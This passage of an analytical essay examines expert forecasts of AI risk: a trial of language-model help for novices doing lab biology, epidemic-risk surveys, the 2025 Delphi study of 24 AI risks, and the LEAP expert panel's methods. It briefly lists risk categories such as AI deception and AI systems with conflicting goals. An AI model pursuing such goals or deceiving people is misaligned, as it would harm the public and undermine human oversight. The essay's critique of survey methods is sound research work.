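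All this assumes that the test was a good condition to choose. A high score shows that a model can answer difficult questions written by experts, but the risk depends on what people can do with those answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model, says that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. The report used only the questions without images and warns against treating the result as a score on the whole test. "Matching the virologists" can therefore mean different things depending on which questions the model answered.

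*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to language models helps novices carry out laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core set. The available models included o3, which had already met the survey's condition. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

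Four of the 77 novices with language models completed the core set (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. Novices with the models got further through the procedures, though, reaching 21 of 22 monitored steps more often than the other group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

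So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If language models had doubled the odds of completing the core set, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. Those rates were expert guesses, and they were much too high.

The result is still hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the 1.5%, which is that a model that matches virologists on a test gives many more people the ability to cause an epidemic. In the trial, models at that level gave novices modest help at best. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, often don't know what to ask and don't notice wrong answers. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the language models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at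 the one task for which the team could check this.

One could still defend the 1.5% estimate by arguing that the danger comes from people with some training, who were not in the trial and whom a model might help much more. The researchers also made the work easier than in real life by supplying the materials and splitting the work into separate tasks, but harder by allowing only eight weeks and no human help. At least for novices, forecasters should not treat a test score as a measure of practical ability. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, describe a similar shift in the test makers' work, from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

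The trial's finding of "no significant difference" applies to summer 2025 and, like the 0.3%, becomes outdated with time. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the trial was running, the second in its final week. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session, and warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. By September 2026, none of the trial's models was among the four that the institute selected as the most capable for a forecasting project. Novices may also have become better at using such systems.

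### A second survey, with the same baseline

The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again. The survey closest to a repeat so far involved different people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes this survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey began after Hong's team contacted the institute in August 2025, so the test condition had already been met for months.

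If these respondents had known that and reasoned like the first panel, their median for 2028 should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline, even though the event was defined slightly more broadly. An outbreak could now qualify by causing either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages.

The two panels may have held different views, and some members of the second may not have heard about the test result. The question itself may also account for part of the first panel's 1.5%. Asking people to imagine one specific, alarming capability draws their attention to it, as naming an outcome did for the doctors in Tel Aviv. The same capability may affect their estimates less when they learn of it among a year's other news. Distinguishing these explanations would require new answers from the original experts. The middle half of the second panel's answers ranged from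 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, so its median is a poor guide to any one member's estimate.

The second panel also predicted the trial's results before seeing them.

| Share of novices completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
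| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The first panel underestimated how well models would do on a test, and the second overestimated how much models would help people. An estimate that predicts test scores from AI progress, and then practical ability from test scores, can contain both errors, which may partly cancel out unnoticed. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance.

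Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked for new conditional forecasts, this time based on what people achieve in a laboratory. Forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. The first panel gave nearly the same estimate, 1.25%, when it assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. The tasks were not identical, and two numbers are weak evidence that different panels answer similar questions consistently.

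A laboratory trial is a more relevant condition than a written test, but it takes much longer. Researchers can run a written test soon after a model's release, while Hong's team needed eight weeks of sessions and another six months to publish. A condition that depends on such a trial could therefore be met long before anyone finds out. The second panel expects slow change, as the first panel did on the virology test. Its median forecast is a success rate of 7% if someone repeats the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

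Forecasters can also update a condition regularly so that it doesn't become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel has also forecast harms under different scenarios for AI progress, and the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts. Each model first predicts the top score on a general index of AI capability six months ahead, then estimates the risks if the actual score is higher or lower. Because the institute repeats the exercise every week, the condition always refers to the near future.

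The dashboard covers human-caused epidemics, but readers cannot treat its figures as a direct continuation of the two surveys, because one of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. An epidemic that killed 20,000 people and cost $500 billion would meet that threshold but would not count in either survey.

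## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

Saeri and colleagues used a broader definition of catastrophe than the epidemic surveys because they wanted to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI-designed weapons, on one scale. They ran a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds, in which experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could change them in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

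### One hundred points over five levels

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over five years, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the definitions of the five levels. They cover ten types of harm, including these three:

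| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
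| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached.

The next table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity. The with-mitigations figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade news site.

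| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own conflicting goals. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fit both categories. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

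Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 stayed at or above 5%.

As in the surveys of AI researchers, the intervals around the averages don't show how much the experts agreed. About 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, and an interval of that width from 120 people implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Since the average was only 21.5% and no answer could be below zero, many experts must have given much less than the average and a few much more. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, the project's results page, wrongly describes such figures as the percentage of experts who chose "Catastrophic".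 Experts did not choose a single level, so 21.5% is the average number of points they gave to that one.

The figures also don't give an overall probability of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same possible catastrophe, the chance could be as low as 10%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures for this reason. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), one of the researchers refers to "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI". That is consistent with the data, but a reader could easily mistake it for the experts' overall estimate.

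### What counts as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues needed a common scale to compare deaths with lost privacy or damaged democracies, so they adapted two existing scales of AI harm. They accept that the same level may not be equally severe across types of harm. For example, a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

The money threshold is also much easier to meet than the death threshold. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to 1 million deaths values each death at $100,000. One expert on the panel pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society were flourishing. The researchers argue that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite US guidelines for dams. The money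 threshold weakens this comparison, because $100 billion in lost salaries is a different kind of event from a dam failure that drowns people.

The threshold for catastrophe was originally $10 billion. Six experts in a pilot test said this was too low, because by some estimates the damage already exceeded it. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so losses between the two amounts fit neither level. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey more demanding. An expert who thought such losses had a 30% chance therefore had to put those 30 points in a level that didn't fit, and the choice could change their probability of catastrophe by 30 percentage points.

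Experts also had to decide whether the $100 billion meant one disaster or the total over five years. At least one expert used the second reading, commenting that AI-assisted scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year". On that reading, a catastrophe from fraud is almost certain, perhaps even if AI does not improve. Most of the 93 experts on fraud probably did not answer this way. If more than about a fifth of them had given catastrophe nearly 100 points, fraud, rather than dangerous capabilities, would have had the highest average.

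Another expert asked whether harm meant all damage involving AI or only the damage that wouldn't have happened without it. When Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the study in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, raised a similar problem by asking how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, AI might just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. Giving each version of the questions to half of a panel would test this.

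### Scenarios, earlier answers and chosen expertise

Saeri and colleagues kept the scenarios short because they feared that a detail such as a percentage of GDP spent on safety would anchor the answers without meaning much to the experts. As a result, experts may have imagined different policies. One expert's idea of pragmatic mitigations included compulsory tests before a model's release and controls on computing power, while another had in mind low-cost steps that would leave most of the harm in place. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore isn't an estimate of any particular policy's effect.

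Every expert also answered for both scenarios, and the word "mitigations" suggests that the second answer should be lower. Average severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. One expert noticed that their own answers had shifted by about five percentage points and asked how much of such a round number was bias. Giving each scenario to a different half of the panel would remove the pressure to show a difference but make the comparison less precise.

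In the second and third rounds, the form already contained each expert's previous answers. This saved time for people rating several risks in two scenarios, but it also made it easiest to keep the old number. An unchanged answer in November might mean the expert had read the other arguments and rejected them, or that they hadn't looked at the question again. Experts who did reconsider saw charts of the panel's answers, other people's comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. These gave them new information, as a Delphi study should, but also numbers that could serve as anchors.

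Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They acknowledge that specialists may be less well calibrated, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they have chosen to study. Recruitment could have had a similar effect, since some panelists volunteered through a public form.

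The ranking is harder to interpret because different people rated different risks. PPC Land reports a 17% probability of catastrophe from environmental harm, which puts that risk above competitive dynamics. The danger may be greater, or the few environmental specialists may have been more worried than the other raters. A separate question avoids this problem because it went to the whole panel, who chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. The risks of power centralization and of weapons and cyberattacks came near the top of both lists, so their high position doesn't depend only on who rated them. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the panel's concerns but 20th by severity.

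### The pull of an even spread

The five levels may have affected the answers through partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the options offered. An even spread would put 20% on catastrophe, and the two highest results were 21.5% and 21.0%. Nobody has tested this effect on the panel, so it is only a hypothesis.

Some of the results are consistent with experts spreading their probabilities evenly across the scale's categories. Very different risks got fairly similar probabilities of catastrophe, all between 5% and 21.5%. The result for harm to AI systems themselves is the most suspicious. The scale had no category for such harm, and several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, yet the average probability of catastrophe was still at least 5%. People who don't know how to answer are the most likely to spread their probabilities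 evenly.

Other results show that the experts did not divide their points equally among the levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates average severity by weighting each level, from 1 to 5, by its probability. An even spread would give 3.0, but the five risks in the results table scored between 3.44 and 3.49. For false information, experts put only 12.8% on catastrophe, so much of the rest must have been on "substantial" and "severe". With mitigations, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, although the number of levels stayed the same. Some individual answers were also very uneven. For discrimination, one expert put 70% on substantial harm, 30% on severe harm and nothing on catastrophe.

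A partial pull towards 20% remains possible. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of the expert's real belief and an even spread, with weight w on the even spread:

answer = w × 20% + (1 − w) × belief

If w is the same for every risk, it cannot be more than 35%, because with a higher weight no average could be as low as the 7% figures in the results table. Rearranging the formula gives the average belief behind a reported figure.

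| Reported probability | Real belief if w is 20% | Real belief if w is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | 21.9% | 22.3% |
| 12.8% | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| 10.0% | 7.5% | 4.6% |

A pull towards 20% would hardly change the two results closest to 20%. It would raise the lower probabilities most, which makes the count of 18 risks above 10% more doubtful than the estimate for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues also say that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

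The calculation assumes that experts treated all five levels as possible, but several comments suggest that they did not. One expert gave negligible harm 0% because unemployment among new software engineers had already cost more than $10,000. If an expert rules out the two lowest levels, an even spread over the remaining three puts 33% on catastrophe. With a 20% weight on that even spread, a reported estimate of 21.5% would reflect a real belief of 18.5%, so even the highest results could be somewhat inflated.

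A split-sample experiment would settle the question. Researchers would randomly divide the experts into three groups and change only the levels below catastrophe. One group would see the original five-level form. Another would see negligible, minor and substantial harm merged into one level, leaving three levels. The third would see each of the four lower levels split in two, making nine. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% but gave 20% weight to an even spread across the levels would answer 12% on the original form, 14.7% on the three-level form and 10.2% on the nine-level form. If the groups' averages did not differ in this way, the five levels would probably not be a serious problem.

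This test would need a large panel. With 60 experts in each of two groups and answers as varied as those about dangerous capabilities, researchers would probably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more. Combining answers across risks would help, since the average expert claimed expertise in about eight of them. The researchers would also have to compare the groups before showing anyone the other experts' answers.

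### Forecasts with a higher threshold

Saeri and colleagues cite much lower estimates from forecasting tournaments, from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 to 2,150 times as high. They point out that their own definition was more lenient. The 2022 tournament on existential risk required about 800 million deaths, 800 times as many as the Delphi study.

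The difference in the number of deaths could explain much or all of this gap. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by a fixed factor. Raising the threshold from 1 million to 800 million deaths is 2.9 tenfold increases. The table shows the result if all of the 21.5% concerned deaths, and if only 5 percentage points did and the rest concerned financial losses and other harms.

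| Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by | 800 million deaths, starting from 21.5% | 800 million deaths, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.006% |

Many of these results fall within the range of the tournament estimates, so two people could agree completely about AI and still report 21.5% and 0.2%. But nobody knows which row of the table is right, or how many of the 21.5 percentage points referred to deaths. If an AI system able to kill a million people could usually kill most of humanity, raising the threshold would barely change the estimates, and the gap would mostly reflect real disagreement.

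Differences in the death threshold cannot be the only cause of such gaps, as a comparison with the epidemic surveys shows. The biosecurity experts' median for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3% for one year, or about 1.5% over five years at a constant rate. The Delphi panel gave 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, although its death threshold was ten times higher. Its question also covered hacking, other weapons and financial losses, which should raise the probability, but the choice of experts may matter too.

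How researchers combine answers adds to the difference. The Delphi study reports means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the biosecurity survey and the tournament's main results use medians.

Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. As an example, they cite a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its threshold is far lower than the study's for deaths and twice as high for money, so agreement between the two would not prove much.

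### Nine months later

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study is a snapshot of a fast-changing technology and that framing effects may have influenced the answers. By publication, nine months of the five-year period had passed. If the 21.5% was the probability of a single event with a constant rate, the remaining risk would have been about 19%. If it was the probability that losses over the five years would reach a threshold, the passing of time would not reduce the risk in this way, because each month's losses would bring the total closer to that threshold.

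The meaning of "business as usual" also changed. In September 2025, existing practices included the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026. PPC Land reports that over the following months those duties were delayed and several other legal changes were made. The table matches these changes, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, to the estimates they could affect.

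| Change | Date | Delphi estimates it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes changing the AI Act's timetable | November 2025 | Governance failure |
| Council of Europe publishes guidelines on discrimination by algorithms | February 2026 | Discrimination, unequal performance across groups |
| Trial finds no significant benefit from AI for novices in a biology laboratory | February 2026 | Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities |
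| European Commission drafts rules for investigating and fining developers of general-purpose AI | March 2026 | Governance failure, competitive dynamics |
| EU negotiators agree to postpone duties for high-risk systems until at least 2027 | May 2026 | Governance failure, discrimination, lack of transparency |
| Munich court holds Google liable for false claims in its AI search summaries | May 2026 | False information |

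These changes could move the estimates in different directions. The court ruling gives companies a reason to prevent false claims, while the delay to the AI Act should make governance failure look somewhat more likely. Saeri and colleagues also cite a 2026 TIME article about Anthropic dropping its main safety pledge, which could raise the estimates for competitive dynamics and governance failure. Experts who revised their answers in late November could have taken the Commission's proposal into account, unlike those who left their September answers unchanged.

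The highest estimates depend more on what AI systems can do than on European law. One expert based their reasoning about AI with conflicting goals on a forecast that by 2030 models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. If models reach that level sooner, the danger this expert described could arrive earlier in the five-year period. The same would apply to the risks from dangerous capabilities and from weapons and cyberattacks, since an AI system that can work independently for longer could be more useful to an attacker.

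Saeri and colleagues propose repeating the study as AI capabilities change and running a separate study to agree on a better severity scale. If every expert in the next study used a new scale, it would be impossible to tell whether the scale or the later date had changed the answers, so some would still need to use the old scale.

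## The monthly panel of AI experts since 2025

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people about AI roughly once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of them: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take part.

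The institute wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult, so it drew up a list of highly cited researchers, employees of leading AI companies and think-tank staff. About 7% of the people on the list took part. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, but giving those with ties less weight barely changed the results.

Each wave has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Experts receive $2,000 a year, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. It scores a probability by the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event is 30% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for answering 30% and 0.25 for answering either 10% or 50%, so an honest answer minimizes the expected penalty. This scoring method requires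 a verifiable outcome, which is hard to arrange for a question as broad as how fast AI will progress.

Panelists also see background information and recent figures, which save them time but can act as anchors. In the third wave they read that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, and the median expert predicted 18% by 2030. A new version of the study behind the 2% figure later implied about 4.1%. Murphy and colleagues therefore describe the forecast as a fourfold increase, but the experts had predicted a ninefold increase relative to the 2% they were shown. Starting from the newer figure, they would have predicted about 37% if they were thinking in multiples, or about 20% if they were adding percentage points.

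Asking the same people again shows whether opinions have changed or only the sample has. Suppose 100 experts rate the future importance of AI, half of them at 9 and half at 7, for an average of 8. If 20 of the experts who chose 7 stop answering, the average rises to 8.25 though nobody has changed their mind. This could easily happen in LEAP, where the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second. Comparing each person's new answer with their earlier one avoids the problem, but it gives no information about the people who left.

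### Predicting a vote in 2030

The first wave described three scenarios for AI's abilities by the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, it can write a prize-winning novel and outcompete any human software engineer. The institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches what happened. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

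The original report presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. In December 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, explained why a share of future votes is different from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it does not, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her average expectation for the share of votes is:

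0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

So she should answer 36%, although she believes rapid progress is only 23% likely. The average is her best answer because the institute scores such predictions by squared error. If it used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

Some intermediate figures in titotal's post are inconsistent, though this does not affect the argument. In its example of a 57-person panel, "rapid" gets 49 votes if progress is rapid and 13 if it is not. The post then lists the best answer as 20 votes under squared error and 11 under absolute error, but 49 and 13 would give 21 and 13. The correct vote counts are 51 and 11, which are 90% and 20% of 57. Their weighted average is about 20 votes, or 35% of the panel, which differs from 36% only because of rounding.

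The same equation also gives the expert's own probability from her answer. If she makes these assumptions about the panel and answers 23%, her own probability of rapid progress must be about 4%, because 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.04 is roughly 0.23.

| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it is not | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
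| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The published figure is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI, depending on how reliable the experts think their colleagues will be.

Bouchard (2025) first raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard compared the question to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree, whatever happens, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely expects the share to be close to either 0% or 100%. Under squared-error scoring, that person's best answer is still 51%, the same as their probability of an eruption. A vote share can stand in for a probability when everyone will later agree about what happened, but experts may well disagree about whether AI progress was moderate or rapid.

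In early December 2025, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction cannot show which question the panelists thought they were answering. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misunderstanding it. If some people gave a probability and others a vote share, the 23% average mixes the two.

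Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without a vote the institute could not score the forecasts. Karger also gave the example of a stubborn panelist called Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens but can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. He also pointed out that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one question does little damage to them.

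titotal accepts this last point, but objects that one number cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who is unsure about AI and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. The post recommends asking for the probability directly, then adding a second question that the institute can score. This seems right. The institute already asks some questions it does not intend to score, including one in the same wave about AI's impact on society by 2040.

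A later question came closer to this advice. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, wave 8 asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that beats most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this does happen, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

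The institute's heading for this result mentions a median forecast of 2050 but leaves out the "if". An expert who gave these answers thinks there is only a 40% chance (80% of 50%) of agreement by 2050. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, assuming it rises steadily between the two dates. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a similar complaint about wave 5, arguing that the institute's blog post lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment maintains the pool of superforecasters and has an interest in how people describe their views, but the missing condition in wave 8 makes its complaint plausible.

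### No option for a standstill

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can make a song as good as one from a major record label, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considers this close to human-level AI and suspects that presenting it as the slowest option anchored panelists on fast progress. None of the scenarios fit the view of someone who expected AI to stop improving.

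One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to pick the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Some people had told the team that the slow scenario had already come true. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that panelists did not seem to find the slow scenario very demanding, since they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that if they had given it 95%, someone could just as easily have argued that they had seen through the framing.

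Bouchard is right that researchers cannot measure how much a question's wording matters by asking only one version. Grace and colleagues found the 69-year gap between "tasks" and "occupations" only because they asked about both. But this does not show that the effect in LEAP was large. Adding a standstill option would reduce an equal split from 33% per scenario to 25%. If panelists gave that equal split a weight of 20%, as in the earlier examples of partition dependence, the average for rapid progress would fall by less than two points. The effect could be larger if people favor the middle of whatever range they see. About half of the expected votes went to the moderate scenario, and adding a standstill option at one end would put the slow scenario nearer the middle.

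The institute could test this by giving half the panel a fourth option. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that they had tested the default values on their interactive charts and the order of the answer options, and that they planned to vary the wording and order of questions. They promised to publish the first results later, but the institute's summaries of waves 4, 8, 9 and 10 do not include any of these results.

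### The first repeated question

In wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question for the first time. Panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from 5 to 10, borrowed from the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

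A total of 264 experts and superforecasters had answered both times, about nine months apart.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The respondents, wording and scale all stayed the same, so changes in them cannot explain the increases. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so these changes are larger than they look. If each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.20 corresponds to about 1.6 times the impact, and a rise of 0.39 to about 2.5 times.

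Individual answers moved much more than the averages. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some may have had good reasons, but others may have remembered the scale differently or been in a different mood. Asking a few panelists the same question again after a week or two with little news would show how much answers vary without new information. Such random variation mostly cancels out in an average, so it is a bigger problem for studying individuals than for studying the group.

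The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument had barely reduced the disagreement about extinction. Perhaps news about AI is more persuasive than other people's arguments, or perhaps people find it easier to agree about AI's importance than about its dangers. LEAP's procedure may also have contributed. Panelists can see the rest of the panel's answers once the institute publishes a wave, so some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts because they saw that experts expected a greater impact.

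### Overtaken within weeks

Several of LEAP's forecasts became outdated very quickly, even though monthly surveys should leave less time for that to happen. In wave 4, which closed on 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

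A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% meant solving five of them. When panelists answered, each of the four leading models had solved one. With so few problems, the model's long-run success rate on problems of this difficulty could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 62%.

The experts were also forecasting the highest score on a test whose problems change over time. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average has about a 16% chance of solving at least five in any one set of 15. Over four separate sets, the chance of doing so at least once is about 50%. The highest score can therefore rise through luck alone, and it can never fall. Experts who had a typical score in mind should have given higher forecasts. Even so, a jump from one problem to five is hard to explain by luck alone, and most of the experts evidently had not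 expected it so soon.

In Wave 8, the record that experts were asked to forecast was broken while the survey was still open. The question asked for the longest time horizon, as measured by the evaluator METR, that AI would reach by the end of 2026 at an 80% success rate. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours, and the rise from 1.5 hours was more than four-fifths of the increase that experts had expected by December.

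The survey stayed open for three weeks, so panelists who answered in April had seen different evidence from those who answered after 8 May, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports a single median for each group. Recording the date of each answer would let the organisers compare responses from before and after new evidence appeared, though late respondents may also differ in other ways.

The forecast about mathematics lasted longer. In wave 2, panelists gave the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Six were still open when panelists answered. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters responded between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. A proof produced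 with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six, in November 2026.

At a constant rate, a 20% chance by the end of 2030 implies about a 5% chance in the first 14 months. Experts who expected AI to improve would have put the chance in those months even lower. A quarter of the experts had given at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. The proof does not refute a forecast of 10%, but it favours a forecast of 50% over it by 5 to 1.

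The formal outcome still depends on the question's detailed rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute must report that a solution exists. If the people credited with it say that AI helped them, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. Murphy and colleagues had given this question as an example of one they might repeat after a year to see how opinions had changed. If they repeat it in the same words, the answers will mostly show whether panelists have heard the news. To measure expectations about mathematics, the researchers would have to ask about the remaining problems.

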